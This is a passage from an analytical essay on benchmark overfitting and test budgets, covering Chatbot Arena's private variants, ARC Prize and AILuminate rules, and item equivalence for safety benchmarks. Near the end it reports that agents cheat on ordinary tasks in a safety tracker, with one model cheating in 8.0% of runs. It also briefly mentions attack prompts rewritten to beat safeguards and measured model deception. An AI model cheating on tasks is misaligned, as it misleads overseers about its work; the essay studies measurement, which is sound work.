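A fairer comparison uses another of the study's methods, which picks the single best prompt on one half of the questions, scores it on the other half and averages over several splits. Its results were also above the reference value, by 0.1 to 2.3 points. Subtracting these excesses leaves a winner's curse of about 0.7 to 0.9 points, close to the 0.9 points that Xu and colleagues estimated for SWE-bench Verified.

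The search never used the second set of questions, so this error comes from selection, not adaptation. Developers can avoid it by choosing a prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another. Selection is harder to correct when it is hidden. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documented this on Chatbot Arena, where companies tested many private variants of a model and published only the best result.

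### Fresh tests of language models

The best way to detect adaptation would be to repeat the ImageNet experiment with language-model benchmarks. GSM1k, a private rebuild of a public arithmetic test, is close to such a repeat. *NitiBench+* (2026), which introduces a Thai law benchmark, reports that several model families did up to 13 percent worse on GSM1k than on the public test. But that gap could arise because the public questions were in the models' training data, which is a different problem from adaptation to published scores.

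NitiBench+ has a hidden test set, a public validation set and a reserve of 672 unused items. The 13 models tested ranked in nearly the same order on the hidden and public sets, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. This agreement is a useful baseline, but it can't show whether reuse is harmless, because developers had not yet had a chance to adapt to the benchmark.

Contests with small test sets or determined entrants provide clearer evidence of adaptation. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) describes an entry to a contest whose public leaderboard used only 103 images. Design choices that had improved the public score by a large amount also helped on the private images, but those that had improved it only slightly did not. The leaderboard showed scores to five decimal places, which made meaningless differences look measurable.

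In another contest, on Kaggle, competitors discussed a trick for one type of puzzle. The trick raised public scores but lowered private ones. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026), by one of the entrants, also reports that the submission with the best public score among those it compares, 0.856, scored 0.832 on the private items, while one with a middling public score scored 0.860 on them. Luck could explain those figures, but the shared trick clearly shows adaptation passing from one developer to another.

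The ARC Prize, a contest on visual reasoning puzzles, faced the same risk on a larger scale. By 2024, its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). With only 100 tasks, the score of a model that solves half of them has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

None of this evidence measures how much developers adapt to a large hidden benchmark over several years. The Kaggle results suggest that the effect is small, but they come from older kinds of models and from contests that discouraged overfitting.

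### How much adaptation a test budget can tolerate

If adaptation is negligible, an operator can deal with the remaining errors by publishing confidence intervals and correcting for the number of tests. That alone would be a big improvement, since *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) found that only 16% of the 445 language-model benchmarks it reviewed used statistical tests to compare models. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, correcting for the number of tests prevented every false promotion but also blocked many real improvements.

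A QPD would take few resources to run in that case, but it would add little except a steady supply of new items, which preserves statistical power for later developers.

The QPD's guarantee fails if adaptation is strong, and even a little adaptation can cause problems. Suppose the operator of the 5,000-item benchmark described earlier had published exact scores on its items for years before turning it into a QPD. The first developer pays for 810 new items and tests a model at a level of 1.67%. The model is no better than the established one, but it has adapted more closely to the old items.

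| Extra false gain on the old items | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| None | 1.7% |
| 0.2 points | 3.3% |
| 0.5 points | 8% |
| 1 point | 25% |
| 2 points | 79% |

An effect of 1 point, which Roelofs and colleagues reasonably describe as small, would make a false discovery about 15 times as likely. Such an effect can invalidate a test for a small gain even if it is harmless in a ranking of very different models. The operator could avoid the problem by starting the QPD with items for which nobody had seen any results and releasing only verdicts from then on.

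Only the difference in adaptation between the two models matters here. If both had gained 1 point from the old items, the gains would cancel out. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) tests whether rankings survive when developers tune every model on the test set. It also cites evidence that when only one model was tuned this way, it climbed into the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting drug properties. Stable rankings may therefore show only that all the models have adapted to a similar degree.

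### A study that would measure adaptation

An operator could measure adaptation directly by randomly dividing a new benchmark's items into two halves. Developers would see scores on one half for a year or two, while the operator kept all results on the other half sealed. The operator would then compare each developer's first model with a final model that the developer had named before seeing its score. The improvement on the open half minus the improvement on the sealed half, averaged across developers, would estimate the effect of adaptation.

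This design separates adaptation from the other errors. Any difference in difficulty between the halves would affect the first and final models about equally, and naming the final model in advance would prevent developers from picking a lucky score. The operator could also give exact scores to a random subset of developers and only verdicts to the rest. A larger gap in the first group would show that detailed feedback caused the difference, provided the groups didn't share what they had learned.

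The study would have to be large to detect an effect of 0.2 points, which is enough to roughly double the chance of a false discovery in the example above. If each half had 5,000 items, and a developer's first and final models got different results on 20% of the items, the estimate for that developer would have a standard error of about 0.9 points. Averaging over 100 developers would reduce this to 0.09 points if the errors were independent, but similarities between the developers' models would make the average less precise.

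Some operators already have part of what they need, a reserve set. NitiBench+ could score past entries on its reserve, though 672 items would reveal only large effects. MLCommons could do the same with AILuminate's reserve prompts if it drew them at random from the same pool as the official ones. Running every model on both sets as soon as it arrives would be safest, because companies often withdraw old models.

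## Who controls the tests when many developers compete

A test budget works only if somebody can count the tests, whether adaptation is weak or strong. The manager of a QPD has to see every request, set the significance level of each test, hide the data and collect payment. Operators of AI benchmarks can do some of this, but the developers are competitors who read one another's results and want to choose which of their own results to publish.

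### What benchmark operators can see and enforce

An operator that keeps its items on a server sees every official test. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, a guide for developers, only AILuminate's official test produces results that a company may publish. Developers can practise beforehand, either offline with an open-source judge or online with the private judge that MLCommons also uses in the official test. MLCommons could count the online practice runs but not the offline ones. A developer could learn from the online runs which unsafe answers the private judge tends to miss, and that knowledge would also apply to the official test.

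Few operators set a significance level. Leaderboards generally publish scores and leave readers to decide which differences are real. On one of Scale AI's mathematics leaderboards, the top two scores were 96.60 and 95.60, each with a margin of error of more than 1 point. A QPD would replace that ranking with the result of a test of whether the first model is better.

Hiding the data is difficult when the operator has to send it to a company's own servers, so ARC Prize calls the tasks it uses for commercial models "semi-private". It requires companies to keep no copies, but accepts that some tasks may leak over time. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) described a method that would make that requirement unnecessary. Google's model runs on the evaluator's prompts inside a sealed computing environment, and cryptographic checks confirm that Google can't see the prompts and the evaluator can't see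 the model's weights.

Unlike a QPD, which charges users for tests, ARC Prize pays for them. Donations fund the organisation, which spends up to $10,000 on a test run and reimburses open-source developers up to $2,500 for a verified record.

Even an operator with all four powers can use them only on developers who take part. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* offers tests on hidden data in a sealed environment, but participation is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can decline.

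### Twenty-seven private variants

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard where members of the public compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operator sees every test and doesn't charge for any of them. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by researchers at Cohere, Stanford, Princeton and other institutions, examined about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers.

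*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model. From January to March 2025, the researchers collected contests from the site and asked each anonymous model who had made it. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all from the weeks before it released Llama 4, and ten to Google. Counting a separate leaderboard for images, Meta had 43. They found none from academic laboratories. Companies could see each variant's score and publish only the one they preferred. The paper reports that the provider with 27 variants then entered the public ranking in second place.

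(Models sometimes misidentify their makers, so the counts are approximate. Cohere also competes on the leaderboard.)

The researchers submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model to see how much a company could gain by luck alone. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. The difference is well within the margin of error, but a company that published only the higher score would have gained 17 points without improving its model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A simulation produced bigger gains, but the paper reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

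Testing also gave companies data. A developer whose model runs on its own servers receives every prompt that users send it, so testing more variants yields more prompts. The researchers estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. On some days, a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in 34% of contests. The highest figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%.

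Training on such data can improve a model's results on Arena prompts. The researchers trained three copies of a small model on mixtures in which none, 30% or 70% of the examples came from Chatbot Arena. On ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts with an AI judge, the copies beat a model from Meta 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. Their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. Some of the advantage may come from repetition, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

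### The operator's reply and its current rules

Arena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, replied that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed. It said the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. Arena itself estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. It also pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human voters, so the training experiment is weak evidence about the live leaderboard. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Arena called it a good thing if private testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences.

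A rough calculation supports Arena on the size of the effect. The lower-scoring copy of the Cohere model had a margin of error of about 21 points, so its standard error was about 11. The best of 27 identical variants would then score about 22 points too high on average. With 50 variants and 3,000 votes each, the excess would be about 14 points, close to Arena's figure and far below 100. But an excess of this size can still move a model several places, since the two identical copies were only 17 points apart and four models ranked between them.

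The dispute over data is partly about definitions. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave its own figure as 40.9%. The researchers' 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for models with downloadable weights gives 38.6%.

Arena has since changed its rules, though less than the researchers wanted. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, still allows developers to test several variants anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant early. After a model's release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, in response to the finding that 205 models had quietly dropped out of use while the official list named only 47.

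Fresh votes are a good remedy for lucky selection, even if nobody knows how many variants a company tried. But if Arena combines them with the earlier votes, some of the luck remains. With 1,000 private votes and 2,000 fresh ones, a third of the original excess would remain. Developers also keep their data advantage under the new rules, because Arena still gives them the conversations from their private tests.

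### What a record of every test would change

A benchmark with fixed items has no stream of fresh votes, so its operator would need another remedy. On the 5,000-item benchmark described earlier, a developer with 27 variants would have to make 27 requests to a QPD. If each request specified a power of 0.9 to detect a 2-point gain, the number of new items required from the developer would fall from about 810 for the first request to about 130 for the last, for a total of about 8,300.

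If none of the variants were really better, and the developer had built them all before seeing any results, the chance that at least one would pass by luck would stay below 5%. With 27 independent tests at the usual 5% level, that chance would be 75%.

A QPD would require a company that tests more variants to contribute more data, which would benefit every later developer. On Chatbot Arena, such a company receives more data instead.

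The manager's record of requests is as important as the charge. Rosset and colleagues designed the QPD partly to avoid publication bias, in which successes get published and failures don't. In Rosset's outline, the manager records each request before agreeing on the power and the price. To prevent selective disclosure, the manager would have to publish that record, because a reader who sees one success needs to know whether there were also 26 failures.

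*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends publishing every variant's score and banning withdrawals. On a benchmark with fixed items, this would give rivals 27 exact scores to adapt to instead of one. Publishing only the number of tests and their verdicts would expose selective reporting while revealing much less about the items.

Even a complete record can't ensure that a company sells the same model it tested. When Arena lists a model before its general release, it now asks for written confirmation that the two models are the same, and removes the score if they differ. Charging for tests also wouldn't correct unequal access to training data. A model trained on Arena conversations may really do better on new Arena prompts, in which case a significance test should accept its higher score. If the model hasn't improved at anything else, the problem is what the benchmark measures.

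### The field as a single user

The 27 variants came from one company. When many companies adapt to one another's results, the question is who should pay for the damage.

The everlasting database limits how much it charges any autonomous user, meaning one whose queries don't depend on anyone else's results. Hardly any AI developers are autonomous, because they read public leaderboards and copy what worked for others. ARC Prize even requires contest entrants to publish their solutions before they receive their final scores. The smallest autonomous group is therefore the whole field.

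This doesn't raise the limit on the total. As Woodworth and colleagues define the term, all the queries ever made form one autonomous user, because there are no other results for them to depend on. Suppose 20 laboratories make 500 queries each. Ignoring logarithms, if they worked in isolation, each would have a limit proportional to √500, or about 22 units, and the 20 limits would add up to about 447. The limit for the whole field is √10,000, or 100 units. Laboratories that read each other's results lose only their individual limits, so any one of them could owe most of the 100 units.

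Suppose the database halts a round when a model's scores on its two hidden samples differ by more than 1 point. Laboratory A makes hundreds of queries, and the gap for its best model rises to 0.9 points. A publishes the model's design. Laboratory B copies it, adds a small change that widens the gap to 1.1 points, and submits its first query. The round halts, and B has to supply about 3.13 million items if this is query 10,000 in the earlier example, while A supplied about 25 items for each of its most recent queries. B could not have foreseen this, because the manager publishes only a noisy score from one of the samples.

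The manager could spread the 3.13 million items evenly over 10,000 queries by requiring 313 items for each. But all users would then help supply the items needed for adaptation, including the non-adaptive users whom the two rates are meant to protect.

A QPD never halts testing, and its users know in advance how many new items a test will require. Access to rivals' results also raises that number if the manager allows for adaptation by counting the possible histories of verdicts, as suggested earlier. On the 5,000-item benchmark, the sixth test for a 2-point gain would then require about 2,000 new items instead of 450. The extra 1,550 items account for what the sixth developer might have learned from the five earlier verdicts, and that developer must provide them even without having looked at those verdicts.

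The manager could avoid much of this increase by reporting each verdict only to the developer who paid for it. But companies advertise their successes, and secret verdicts would bring back selective disclosure.

### Free riders, split accounts and small developers

Falling prices reward developers who wait, as does the public release of old samples after another developer's halt. Aharoni and Rosset regard the falling prices of a QPD as fair compensation for scientists who delay a test and risk losing the novelty of their hypothesis. AI companies have an even stronger reason to hurry, since a late result may miss a product launch. But the first query to an everlasting database costs 10,000 times as much as query 10,000. Few would volunteer to make it, so the database would probably need a sponsor to pay for its early use.

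Opening extra accounts wouldn't lower the price for a developer in either scheme, because the price doesn't depend on who is asking. But a developer might avoid paying the high price for a risky query by using a shell company with no assets. The company could make the query and then refuse to pay, unless the manager had asked for a deposit.

Whether small developers can afford these prices depends on the cost of an item. If it cost $10 to write and check a test item, the first 2-point test on the 5,000-item benchmark would cost about $8,100, a little less than ARC Prize's limit for a single run. The sixth test with protection against adaptation would cost about $20,000. A large AI company could easily pay either sum, but a university group might not be able to. A halt in the everlasting database would cost $31 million, enough to deter most companies too.

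Aharoni and Rosset suggest a public funding agency as a possible manager. The agency could supply new samples steadily or in batches and keep tests affordable for universities and small companies.

Subsidies would also make split accounts worthwhile again. If every developer were entitled to three free tests, a developer with ten accounts would get 30. The agency would need to check applicants' identities, as funding agencies already do.

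Public money would also reduce the risk, raised by Truong and colleagues, that a private operator selling access or advice shapes its benchmark to suit paying clients. In a QPD, every developer under test is a paying client. ARC Prize, which accepts donations from AI companies, tries to protect its independence by naming its donors, giving them no special access, and barring staff with an interest in a company from decisions about that company.

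### Rules that operators use instead of prices

Operators already ration access to hidden items by other means.

| Operator | Who can take the test | What developers receive | New items |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize, verified leaderboard | Models that ARC Prize selects | A public score from a single run | A new version about once a year |
| MLCommons, AILuminate | Developers who apply | A grade they may publish, and practice scores they may not | Reserve prompts |
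| Scale AI's *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024) | By default, developers new to the prompts | A public score | Updates planned several times a year |
| Arena | Any developer, with several variants | Private scores and conversations before release, then a public score | Constant new prompts from users |

Scale AI's rule deals with adaptation most directly. By default, a model can enter a leaderboard only if its developer has never had a model tested on those prompts. Developers cannot adapt to their own earlier scores, although they can still learn from other developers' scores. The rule uses up prompts quickly, because a company that releases three models a year needs three sets. Scale AI makes exceptions for major launches when it thinks the risk of overfitting is low, and shows those models in grey. These exceptions are likely to include the models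 people most want to compare.

ARC Prize relies on selection and on limited feedback. It tells companies not to use the test as a development tool. It normally tests commercial models only if their makers earn more than $10 million a month from them, on the theory that paying customers would punish a company for overfitting. The revenue threshold also makes false accounts impractical, but it sends small developers to a separate leaderboard with less checking. ARC Prize publishes results within 30 days of a model's release or, if the model is already public, within 30 days of the test, so a company cannot hide the score of a model it sells. The policy sets no deadline for publishing the results of a model that is never released, so a company could still test several candidates and release only one.

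Before ARC Prize accepts an open-source record, it compares the entry's scores on public and semi-private tasks. It allows a difference of 10 points on the first version of its test, 3 on the second and 15 on the third, because the public and semi-private tasks are not equally difficult. This check can catch an entry that has memorised the public answers, but not an adaptive gain of 1 or 2 points. The everlasting database uses a similar comparison, but between two random samples and with a much smaller tolerance.

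ARC Prize decides the winners of its Kaggle contests on a separate private set, according to its *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*. This is the usual practice on Kaggle. Entrants get no feedback from the final set, so they can't adapt to it, and one set can serve a whole contest. A permanent leaderboard never closes, so it would need a new final set each time a winner was chosen.

Most operators eventually replace their test items, usually after a set time or once scores no longer distinguish between models. The ARC-AGI-2 contest ends in 2026. MLCommons (2026) reports that BenchRisk, an independent framework for assessing benchmarks, gave 26 benchmarks a median longevity score of only 5 out of 100. Elapsed time is a poor measure of how much developers have adapted to a test set, since a set might receive ten submissions in a year or ten thousand. The two pricing schemes tie the purchase of new items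 to how much the set is used.

### Automated researchers

The number of submissions could soon grow much faster, because AI agents can now adapt submissions to earlier test results. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that agents working as alignment researchers had reduced ten measured failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. This is valuable safety work, but it involves trying a change, checking the measurement and trying again, and doing that repeatedly on the same test set makes its results less reliable.

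In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, one agent could test up to 1,600 changes in a single run. Ten such searches, one for each failure, could produce 16,000 adaptive tests.

A human team must build 1,600 models before submitting them, which limits how fast it can adapt. Agents remove most of that limit, so requiring new items in exchange for tests would matter more. On the 5,000-item benchmark, an agent that requested 1,600 tests for a 2-point gain would have to contribute more than 2 million new items if the manager allowed for adaptation by counting histories. An agent that searched on practice data and requested only four hidden tests would have to contribute about 5,100.

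The experiment with REUSE suggests that the second approach need not slow the agent down if developers have a large supply of practice prompts they can use freely.

An outside operator can't count the tests that agents run if they work only on a company's own measurements, but it could still require a paid test on hidden items before the company publicly claims that its model has become safer. Agents that share notes would count as one autonomous user, like the laboratories that read each other's papers.

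### Accounting without a gatekeeper

Scientists faced a similar problem with open data before AI agents existed. In 2020, Thompson and colleagues warned of "dataset decay" in databases that anyone can download. Nobody can see every test run on such a database or put the tests in order, so each team corrects only for its own tests. The same is true of a benchmark with public items.

Software could at least make each team's own records reliable. With *Tacet*, a Python library, an analyst can describe data freely, but each claim uses up part of a budget of permitted error. The software rejects a claim if the evidence is too weak for the remaining budget or the analyst has chosen the wrong kind of test. It also keeps a permanent record of which results the analyst looked at to select the data, so an analyst who picks out the tasks on which a rival failed can't later treat them as a sample chosen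 in advance.

*Tacet*'s main example is the leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. The leaderboard's 134 entries imply 8,911 claims that one system is better than another. When the software processed these claims in an order fixed in advance, such as by submission date, the budget supported none of them, but in some random orders it supported several hundred.

A smaller example in the paper shows why the order matters. Two claims have p-values of 0.00195 and 0.01367, and the first claim tested gets a threshold of 0.0125. If the stronger claim goes first, it passes, and the reward for passing raises the next threshold to 0.01875, so the weaker claim passes too. If the weaker claim goes first, it fails, the threshold halves to 0.00625, and only the stronger claim passes.

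An analyst working alone can test the most promising claims first. Competing developers would fight over the order, since each would want to follow a rival's success and avoid following a failure. They could keep separate accounts, but then the limit on false discoveries would apply to each developer and not to the whole field. If 20 laboratories each kept the chance of a false discovery to 5%, and none had a real gain to find, the chance that at least one would announce a false gain could reach 64%, assuming independent results. In a quality-preserving database, the order of testing can change how much new data a developer's test requires but not the test's power, provided that a manager sees the whole sequence of tests.

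## Whether a safety benchmark can be topped up with equivalent items

Even a manager who sees every test needs to be able to buy new samples with the proceeds, and both pricing schemes rely on those samples coming from the same distribution as the old ones. Such samples are harder to find for a safety benchmark than for a medical database, because people write the benchmark's items.

### Patients and prompts

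In the proposed replication server for type 2 diabetes, a new sample is another patient. Researchers can recruit from the same clinics under the same rules, and publishing a result about a gene doesn't change the genes of later patients.

Ghosh and colleagues report that three suppliers wrote roughly equal shares of AILuminate's prompts, spread evenly over the 12 hazards and two kinds of user. One kind asks outright for something dangerous, and the other adds a simple pretext, such as being a safety researcher. The prompts are not a random sample of real requests. The test has as many prompts about defamation as about self-harm, regardless of how often people ask chatbots about each. Privacy concerns made it almost impossible to use real conversations.

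The population behind AILuminate is therefore whatever those suppliers would have written if they had carried on under the same instructions. This definition works only while the conditions stay the same. New authors would have different habits, and the policy on acceptable answers can change. For example, a chatbot is currently allowed to give medical or financial advice if it adds a disclaimer, and many passes would become failures if that were no longer allowed.

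Misuse changes fastest, because people who want dangerous answers react to the models' defences. In a preliminary study that Ghosh and colleagues report, the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its attack prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of automatic rewriting. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several frontier models earned ratings of Good or Very Good on AILuminate under ordinary use, but every model tested did worse against prompts designed to break its safeguards.

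A QPD needs new items that match the old ones, while a safety benchmark needs new items that keep up with the danger.

### A 2-point shift in difficulty

Suppose an established chatbot answered 80% of 5,000 prompts safely, and the operator then replaces all the prompts with ones that happen to be 2 points easier. A new chatbot that is no safer will score about 82%. If the operator compares that with the old 80%, using a test at the 5% level, they will wrongly find an improvement about 80% of the time. If the new prompts are 2 points harder instead, a chatbot that is truly 2 points safer will score about 80% and have only a 5% chance of passing.

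Running both models on the same items, as a QPD requires, removes a shift in scores only if it affects both models equally. Suppose the established chatbot's developer has trained it for years to handle the original suppliers' style, and prompts by new authors lower its score by 3 points but a challenger's by only 1. If the two chatbots score equally on the old prompts, the challenger will lead by 2 points on the new ones.

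On the 5,000-item benchmark priced earlier, this has the following effect.

| | Share of new items | Challenger's lead on the whole set | Significance level | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 14% | 0.3 points | 1.7% | 5% |
| Tenth test | 50% | 1.0 point | 0.07% | 17% |

The significance level becomes stricter with each test, but every top-up also increases the bias. By the tenth test, the challenger's chance of passing is about 250 times the nominal level.

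The challenger's lead may be real. If the new prompts resemble current misuse more closely than the old ones, the challenger is the safer product today. The significance test can't determine whether the lead is real, because the two halves of the test set now represent different populations.

An operator can look for such shifts by comparing results on new and old prompts, but a batch of 810 prompts is too small to measure them precisely. The estimated change in the gap between two models would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the operator would usually miss a 2-point change.

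New items can also be too similar to each other. AILuminate's suppliers were allowed to write some prompts as variants of an original "seed". If a batch of 810 prompts consisted of families of five variants, and results within each family had a correlation of 0.5, the batch would carry only as much information as 270 unrelated prompts. A QPD that measured the developer's contribution by the number of prompts would still count all 810.

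For the same reason, developers should pay money rather than supply new items. A developer who wrote the items could choose ones that its own model handled well.

### How AILuminate renews its prompts

MLCommons avoided most of these problems in the first version of its benchmark by drawing the practice and official sets from a single pool. According to its *Robust Assessment Standard*, the suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test required.

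A QPD could work the same way. The operator would commission a large stock of items at the start, keep most of it sealed and release a random batch after each payment. The developer with 27 variants in the earlier example would use up about 8,300 of these items. The items would be truly equivalent, but someone would have to pay for them years in advance, and they would gradually go out of date.

In April 2026, MLCommons announced a different plan, the Continuous Prompt Stewardship System, which it is building this year. The system will retire prompts when measurements show that they no longer distinguish between models or that nearly every model passes them. Prompt authors will include staff, volunteers from member organisations, approved members of the public and paid specialists. Human reviewers will judge the responses that are hard to grade automatically.

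All of this should keep the benchmark relevant, but it also changes the distribution of prompts. Retiring prompts that earlier models answered safely also favours models tested later. Suppose two equally safe chatbots each give unsafe answers to 120 of 12,000 prompts, and 40 of those prompts are the same. The operator has tested only the first chatbot, and retires 3,000 prompts that it answered safely. Its violation rate rises from 1% to 1.33%. The second chatbot, tested later, loses about 20 of its failures along with the retired prompts, so its rate is only 1.11% and it appears safer. Basing the decision on many models would weaken this effect, but prompts that earlier models happened to fail would still be more likely to stay in the benchmark.

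MLCommons plans to manage changes to its set of prompts with item response theory, which exam boards use to compare candidates who took different tests. The method estimates each item's difficulty and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Whenever MLCommons adds or removes prompts, it will recalculate the balance of hazards, difficulty and language, and commission new prompts to fill the gaps.

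New items that match a benchmark's average difficulty may still not be equivalent to the old ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. A new batch could have the right average difficulty and still favour models that refuse strictly.

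AILuminate's grading partly adjusts for changes in difficulty. Four of its five grades depend on the ratio between a chatbot's violation rate and that of a reference, which is the worse of the two best-scoring small open models. If harder prompts double both rates, the ratio stays the same. The fifth grade, Excellent, doesn't adjust because it requires a fixed rate of 0.1%. However, the reference will probably improve over time. A chatbot with a violation rate of 1.2% is Good against a reference of 1.0%, but only Fair once the reference falls to 0.7%.

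The most honest arrangement may be a series of numbered versions, each with its own population. AILuminate's rules already require companies to label results from retired versions as obsolete. For a QPD, separate versions would lose much of the saving. On the 5,000-item benchmark, ten tests for a 2-point gain add about 5,060 items. Starting a new version after the fifth test would raise that to about 6,400, plus another 5,000 to open the second version. The permitted error would also double to 10% unless the versions shared one error budget.

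MLCommons only loosely limits repeated testing within a version. The safeguards listed by Ghosh and colleagues rule out official tests on demand, but MLCommons did not adopt a strict cap on the number of evaluations.

### What 810 items would cost

MLCommons doesn't appear to have published what it paid for each prompt, so any price estimate depends on assumptions about labour. The table shows three possibilities.

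| Type of item | Assumed labour | Cost per item | Cost of 810 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hazard prompt | 25 minutes of writing and checking at $30 an hour | $12.50 | About $10,000 |
| Prompt that needs a specialist, such as a psychiatrist | 1 hour at $150 | $150 | About $122,000 |
| Task for an AI agent, with files and tools | 40 hours at $100 an hour | $4,000 | About $3.2 million |

Human grading would add to the cost. To train its automatic grader, MLCommons had three people label each response. Doing the same for both models' answers to 810 new prompts would cost about $4,900, at two minutes per label and $30 an hour.

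Writing new items also takes time. Toloka, a data company that wrote prompts for AILuminate, had six weeks to deliver its dataset. It began with 200 model prompts that experts helped create, then sent weekly batches to MLCommons for review. A developer about to launch a product would not want to wait six weeks for the items it had paid for, which is another reason to keep a stock of them.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a model's full score on several benchmarks from about ten items, chosen one at a time based on the model's answers. This cut the cost of evaluation by 97–99%. The method is useful for placing a model among 192 very different ones, but it is unlikely to confirm a 2-point gain. It would also reuse the most informative items often, which would make them easier to adapt to.

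Agent benchmarks have the most expensive items and usually the fewest. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results from 17 safety benchmarks and keeps all the items private. One measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, cheated in 8.0% of runs.

Running each scenario many times makes the result for those 25 scenarios more precise, but gives little information about other scenarios. Suppose the difference between two agents' cheating rates has a standard deviation of 15 points from one scenario to the next. With 25 scenarios, a test at the 5% level has a power of 0.9 only if the true difference is at least about 8.8 points, which is more than Neon's whole cheating rate. Detecting a 2-point difference with the same power would take about 480 scenarios, which would cost $1.9 million at $4,000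 each.

It is also unclear what would make a new scenario equivalent to the existing ones. Gray Swan collects attacks for its tests through public competitions, so the attacks partly reflect what worked against the models available at the time.

### Making danger the null hypothesis

A QPD limits the chance of announcing an improvement that isn't real. People who rely on a safety benchmark also fear the opposite error, failing to notice that a new release is more dangerous than the last.

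If the operator tested for deterioration in the same way as for improvement, the null hypothesis would be that the new model is no more dangerous than the old one, and a discovery would be an alarm. The budget's 5% limit would then apply to false alarms, which are less serious than missed deteriorations. With a power of 0.9, each test would still miss one in ten deteriorations of the stated size, so the chance of missing at least one of 20 would be 88%.

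The operator can reverse this by assuming danger and making the developer disprove it.

| Null hypothesis | What a discovery establishes | Error that the budget limits |
|---|---|---|
| The new model is no safer than before | It is safer | Announcing a gain that isn't real |
| The new model is at least 2 points less safe | It has not become 2 points worse | Clearing a model that has |
| The failure rate is at or above the permitted limit | The rate is below the limit | Approving a model that exceeds it |

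Medical statisticians call the second type a non-inferiority test. If two models are equally safe, ruling out a 2-point deterioration takes as many items as detecting a 2-point gain, so the first non-inferiority test on the 5,000-item benchmark would also require about 810 new items.

Small deteriorations can still add up. A single test at the 5% level, with a power of 0.9 for a model just as safe as the old one, passes a release that is 1 point worse about 43% of the time. A company that compared each release only with the one before could lose several points in a few years. Comparing every release with one fixed model would prevent this, as long as that model remained available to run on new items.

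### Why rare failures need so many prompts

A fixed limit on the failure rate is closest to what a buyer wants to know, but verifying a low limit takes many prompts. To show at the 5% level that its violation rate is below 0.1%, a chatbot has to answer 2,995 prompts without a violation. AILuminate has 1,000 prompts per hazard, so a perfect result on one hazard shows only that the rate is below about 0.3%.

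With all 12,000 prompts, a chatbot passes this test only if it has six or fewer violations. AILuminate's Excellent grade allows 12 because it depends only on the measured rate and doesn't require strong evidence that the true rate is below 0.1%. A chatbot whose true rate is exactly 0.1% would earn the grade about 58% of the time but pass the test less than 5% of the time.

The stricter rule would also reject many good models. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would pass only 61% of the time. Raising its chance of passing to 90% would take about 25,500 prompts, or about 306,000 if it had to meet the standard on each hazard separately.

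These tests also cause a problem for the QPD's pricing rule, which keeps prices bounded only if the level a test needs falls faster than the alpha-wealth. In the test of 0.05% against 0.1%, the level eventually falls by only about 0.015% with each new item, while the wealth on the 5,000-item benchmark falls by 0.05%. Prices would rise without limit unless the operator chose a *q* above about 0.99985 at the start.

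Grading errors matter even more at these rates. If a grader wrongly marks one safe response in 200 as a violation, it adds about 60 violations to a test of 12,000 prompts, and even a perfect chatbot could not earn Excellent. Ghosh and colleagues designed AILuminate's grader to miss as few violations as possible, and accepted a high rate of false alarms in return. Much of that bias cancels when chatbots are compared with a reference, but not when they are compared with a fixed limit.

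People could check every response the grader flags, which would take little work when there are only a few dozen. AILuminate's first version did not do this. Finding the violations the grader missed would be much harder, because they are scattered among thousands of responses marked safe. MLCommons cites a 2026 estimate that graders' disagreements over individual items account for 44–61% of the variance in measurements of language-model safety.

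### What a statistically real gain proves

If a developer passes the right test on equivalent items with accurate grading, the model's population score has almost certainly improved, but the model may still be no safer in the ways that matter to its users.

One possible reason is that the benchmark measures general capability rather than safety. Critics call it *safetywashing* to present a gain in general capability as progress in safety. A more capable model may recognize a disguised harmful request simply because it understands text better. Its score then rises without any work on safety, and its remaining failures may be more dangerous because the help it gives is more useful.

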